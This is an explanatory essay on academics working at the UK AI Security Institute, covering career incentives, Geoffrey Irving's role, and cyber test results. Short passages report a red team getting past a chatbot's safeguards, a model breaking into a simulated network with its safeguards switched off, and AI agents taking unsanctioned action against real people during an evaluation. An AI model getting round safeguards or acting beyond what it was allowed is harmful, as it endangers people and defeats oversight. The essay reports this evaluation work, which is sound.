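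The bodies that run the REF announced in 2023 that the next round would drop the minimum number of research outputs for each person. This should help academics who go into government, since their colleagues' papers can make up for the ones they don't write. But departments may still want people who publish a lot.

Influence on policy can count as impact, but only if the university can trace it to research done there. If ministers changed election rules because of the persuasion study, Oxford could reasonably claim the change as impact, since several of its researchers worked on the study. Oxford would find it harder to claim the Safeguards team's work just because one of its academics founded the team. It would have to show that the work drew on research from his Oxford group.

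Any credit also goes to the department, not the individual. A head of department might remember it at promotion time, but the REF doesn't require that, and the effect on policy may take years to appear. A researcher on a short contract could have left by then.

### Why junior researchers may fare differently

Gal and Summerfield already had permanent posts, established reputations and research groups when they joined, which is partly why the government chose them. They would probably have had successful careers without the Taskforce, so their success since then can't show that joining is safe for other people's careers.

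A postdoc on a two-year contract who spends one year on unpublished work has only one year to write the papers that will decide their next job. In the meantime, nobody else will be writing papers that list them as an author. Rajkumar paused his PhD to join the government and had still not finished it two years later.

Irving is more optimistic. He thinks the Institute is one of the best places for people early in their careers to combine public service with advanced technical research, and he mentions the mentoring they get. Davies's position and the credit Hackenburg got for a paper in Science support his view. But Irving was a senior figure there, and people who published well are easier to find than people who didn't. Better evidence would come from following the Institute's junior recruits for several years and comparing them with similar researchers who applied and narrowly missed out.

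Universities can reduce the risk by holding a job open or helping to pay for the time away. A Stanford programme for academics in public service helped the philosopher Rob Reich take leave to advise the US AI Safety Institute, according to Stanford Impact Labs' *Stanford's Rob Reich to Serve as Senior Advisor*. But such leave mostly helps people with permanent posts, because a postdoc whose contract runs out during a secondment has no job to go back to.

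## Geoffrey Irving's two years and the Institute's influence on policy

Geoffrey Irving came to the Institute from Google DeepMind rather than a university, but he held the same post as Gal and Summerfield. He has written the fullest accounts of the post, one soon after joining and another on leaving. Hogarth counted him among the research directors in February 2024, though Irving did not start until April. He later became chief scientist and left in 2026.

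### What he expected and what he found

In *Why I joined AISI*, published in October 2024, Irving gave two main reasons for his move. He thought safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself, and that governments could help by making the risks public and getting companies to coordinate. He also thought very few senior researchers did technical work close to policy, so he could make more difference there than on a company's safety team. He asked many people for advice before moving, and all but one agreed with him.

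Irving also had a more personal motive for leaving. Safety research at an AI company can also speed up the development of AI. He thought this was often worth accepting, but found the arguments for it "uneasy to live in day to day", and leaving was a relief. University researchers usually have less of this problem, so it gives them less reason to leave.

Irving's job was loosely defined at first. The Institute already had people running evaluations, so he asked what he would work on. Someone replied, "What do you think?", and he filled a whiteboard with topics. He started with safety cases, structured arguments that an AI system is safe to use in a particular setting.

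In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving estimates that about 80 per cent of his technical advice was at first on narrow subjects, mainly safety cases. By the end, 80 per cent was broad, spread across most of the Institute's research teams and ranging from the statistics of testing to how fast AI might progress. These figures exclude his policy work, so they don't show how he divided his week. But an academic who wants to keep up a specialism might find that a research director's job leaves little time for it.

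When Irving left DeepMind, he thought he was giving up safety research to advise on policy, because he believed that most of the research worth doing needed a company's models and computing power. He now calls that belief "a bad take". He writes that some work is still easier inside a company, but that company safety teams have settled on a narrow range of methods, partly through groupthink, and outsiders can try others. This is encouraging for universities, though Irving was about to start an independent research organisation when he wrote it, which gave him a motive to believe it.

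Irving seems to have liked working in government. In August 2026 he told 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, that the Institute was less bureaucratic than DeepMind when he joined and became only slightly more bureaucratic as it grew. He also thought many safety researchers at AI companies should move to governments. The interviewer was a former colleague from the Institute.

### Drafting and private advice

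In his first few days, Irving helped with the wording of the Seoul commitments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. Because the commitments were voluntary, precise wording was one of the few things that could make them hard to evade.

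Irving says his job was to make sure the technical details were right, and he went to Seoul with the UK delegation. The evidence for his part in the drafting is his own account, in which he doesn't say what he changed. The AI Security Institute followed up on the commitments in September 2024, when it announced a conference to help companies design their safety plans and put them into practice.

Advice to senior officials is harder to trace. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving promises future research directors "lots of access to very senior government decision makers" and reports many cases in which technical research informed important policy choices, but he names few of them.

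He gave 80,000 Hours a more specific example, about other countries. "Sometimes governments only listen to governments", he said. The Institute could present its own research to a foreign government together with work by METR and Apollo Research, two independent groups that test AI models. Officials took this more seriously than if METR and Apollo had presented the same work alone. This is plausible, since governments are used to sharing sensitive information with each other, but he didn't name a country or a decision that changed as a result.

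### Test results

The effects of published tests are easier to check. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the Institute was the only government organisation outside the US that could test the model. The Institute published its findings six days after the announcement. It reported a significant improvement in multi-step simulated cyberattacks, one of which would take a skilled person about 20 hours.

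Irving says that the British government and others took up these results widely. The New York Times confirms that security experts often cited them, but does not name any policy decision that followed. It also reports that the Trump administration was considering vetting AI models under rules somewhat similar to the Institute's approach. The administration could have arrived at these rules without British help.

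Companies use the results too. Davies told The New York Times that his red team had recently got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The team tells companies what it finds, and they try to fix the problem and report back. Davies is describing his own team's work, but companies do have an interest in fixing weaknesses before criminals find them.

The best evidence of an effect comes from December 2026. The Institute had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that, unlike its earlier simulations, had no deliberate weak point for models to find. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

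The test conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the Institute had switched off the safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The test therefore doesn't show that a member of the public could use the model to break into a real company.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on computer security, responded on the day the results came out. It called them "a significant step up in cyber capability" and told organisations to reassess their risks, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). It also advised them to expose less of their systems to the internet and install security updates within hours. The Institute's tests therefore led an outside body to issue new public advice. The NCSC was not a detached judge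 of the work, though, because it is part of the same government and had reviewed the design of the simulation.

The effect on OpenAI is less clear. The Institute said its results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for the cyber abilities of both models. It had tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, shortly before OpenAI launched the model with that rating. The results could have influenced the rating or simply matched it.

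Irving had left by then, so the December tests are evidence of the Institute's influence, not his. They are also hard to credit to any other individual, because the web page for the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) credits the Cyber and Autonomous Systems team without naming its members. A research director can shape such work by hiring people and choosing what to test, but outsiders can see little of this.

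### Advising ministers directly

Jade Leung had a more direct way to influence policy, because she advised the Prime Minister while she worked at the Institute. When she stepped back in September 2026, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, said that Britain was better prepared for AI thanks to her. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, credited her with securing an AI deal with Ukraine and establishing AI Growth Zones, areas where the government encourages the building of data centres.

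These tributes in the Cabinet Office announcement come from people Leung advised and mention particular results, which is more than Irving's account offers. But politicians usually praise people who step down, and neither the deal nor the zones had much to do with testing AI for danger. Leung also had a full-time job close to the Prime Minister, and a professor who spends part of the week at Oxford would struggle to have the same influence.

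Leung's influence may also have reached other countries. She met government leaders in Australia in 2025, and Australia opened its own AI institute the following year. Olivia Shen of the University of Sydney, who helped organise Leung's visit, told The New York Times that the British institute had become a template for others.

Some people also take their experience to other parts of government. Ollie Ilott, a civil servant and the first director of Hogarth's taskforce, now leads the Prime Minister's new AI Taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

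### Limited powers and access

The New York Times reported in May 2026 that the Institute has no regulatory power and that companies do not tell its researchers how they train their leading models. The Institute depends on companies' goodwill to test those models. After interviewing Irving, the host of The Cognitive Revolution wrote that this voluntary cooperation was working well but that not every developer took part.

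There is no clear sign that the Institute has gone easy on the companies whose models it tests, though an organisation in its position might be tempted to. It says it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. A company could still withdraw its cooperation after a bad result.

The Institute also shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies. Withholding it from the public makes sense when the research describes, for example, a method of getting weapons instructions out of a chatbot. But it means outsiders can't tell whether the Institute's private advice was good or whether anyone followed it.

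In 2026, during a routine cyber evaluation by the Institute, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. The Institute disclosed the incident, tightened the security of its tests and in October published the technical practices it thought AI companies should adopt. The incident may have made companies less inclined to take its advice on safe testing, although some of them had suffered similar failures. Also in October, the journalist Ros Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the Institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew.

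### The change of focus in 2025

Ministers can also change what the Institute works on. When the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it in February 2025, the government said the new name reflected a focus on serious security risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle presented the new name as part of the government's plan for economic growth, and said the Institute's work would not change. The government also said the Institute would not focus on freedom of speech.

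Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies how AI affects society, objected that the new remit excluded bias. He warned that this could leave many harms to people unaddressed, including some that the government had promised to tackle. The timing also raised suspicion that Britain wanted to please the Trump administration, because Britain and the United States had both refused to sign the Paris AI summit declaration three days earlier.

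The Institute's later publications suggest that Kyle and Birtwistle were both partly right. The AI Security Institute has since published work on fraud, AI-generated child abuse images and future crimes. It has continued to study political persuasion, chatbots that flatter their users and AI's effect on productivity at work. None of the blog posts it has listed since the change has bias or discrimination in its title.

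Research on alignment grew. By February 2026 the Institute's Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers, had chosen its first 60 projects and raised £27 million with its partners. The new focus therefore left plenty of room for Irving's and Summerfield's subjects, but an academic who studied discrimination by AI systems would have had much less reason to join.

### From the Institute to Resolution

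Irving said he left because it was better for his partner to be back in the US. Some of his colleagues joined his next venture. In June, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from the Institute's alignment team and Timaeus, a group that works on alignment theory, had formed a non-profit called Sequent. Irving explained that they renamed it Resolution two weeks after the launch because a friend had recently founded a company called Sequent.

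In announcing Resolution, its founders named Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau of the alignment team as co-founders with Irving, and said that more researchers from the team were joining them. They also said that the team had run the Alignment Project. The Institute lost its chief scientist and several of his colleagues around the same time. Irving planned to continue as an adviser, but he may be hard to replace. He told 80,000 Hours that the Institute found senior researchers much harder to hire than talented junior ones.

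The Institute could never match the pay at AI companies, and it now also competes for staff with Resolution, a non-profit. Resolution has a $160 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, equal to a third of the £360 million that the government has put into the Institute. It also promises salaries well above what universities and non-profits normally pay.

The founders gave "We might need to yell" as one reason for not joining an AI company. They thought that if they found only obstacles to alignment, it would be easier to be loud about them from outside. They were comparing themselves with company researchers, but Krueger had a similar complaint about government. Irving has been blunt since he left. In 2024 he wrote that safety research needed more time and that governments could help companies coordinate. In August 2026, when 80,000 Hours asked him when to slow down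 AI development, he answered "Now". The job may have restrained him, or he may have become more worried as the models improved.
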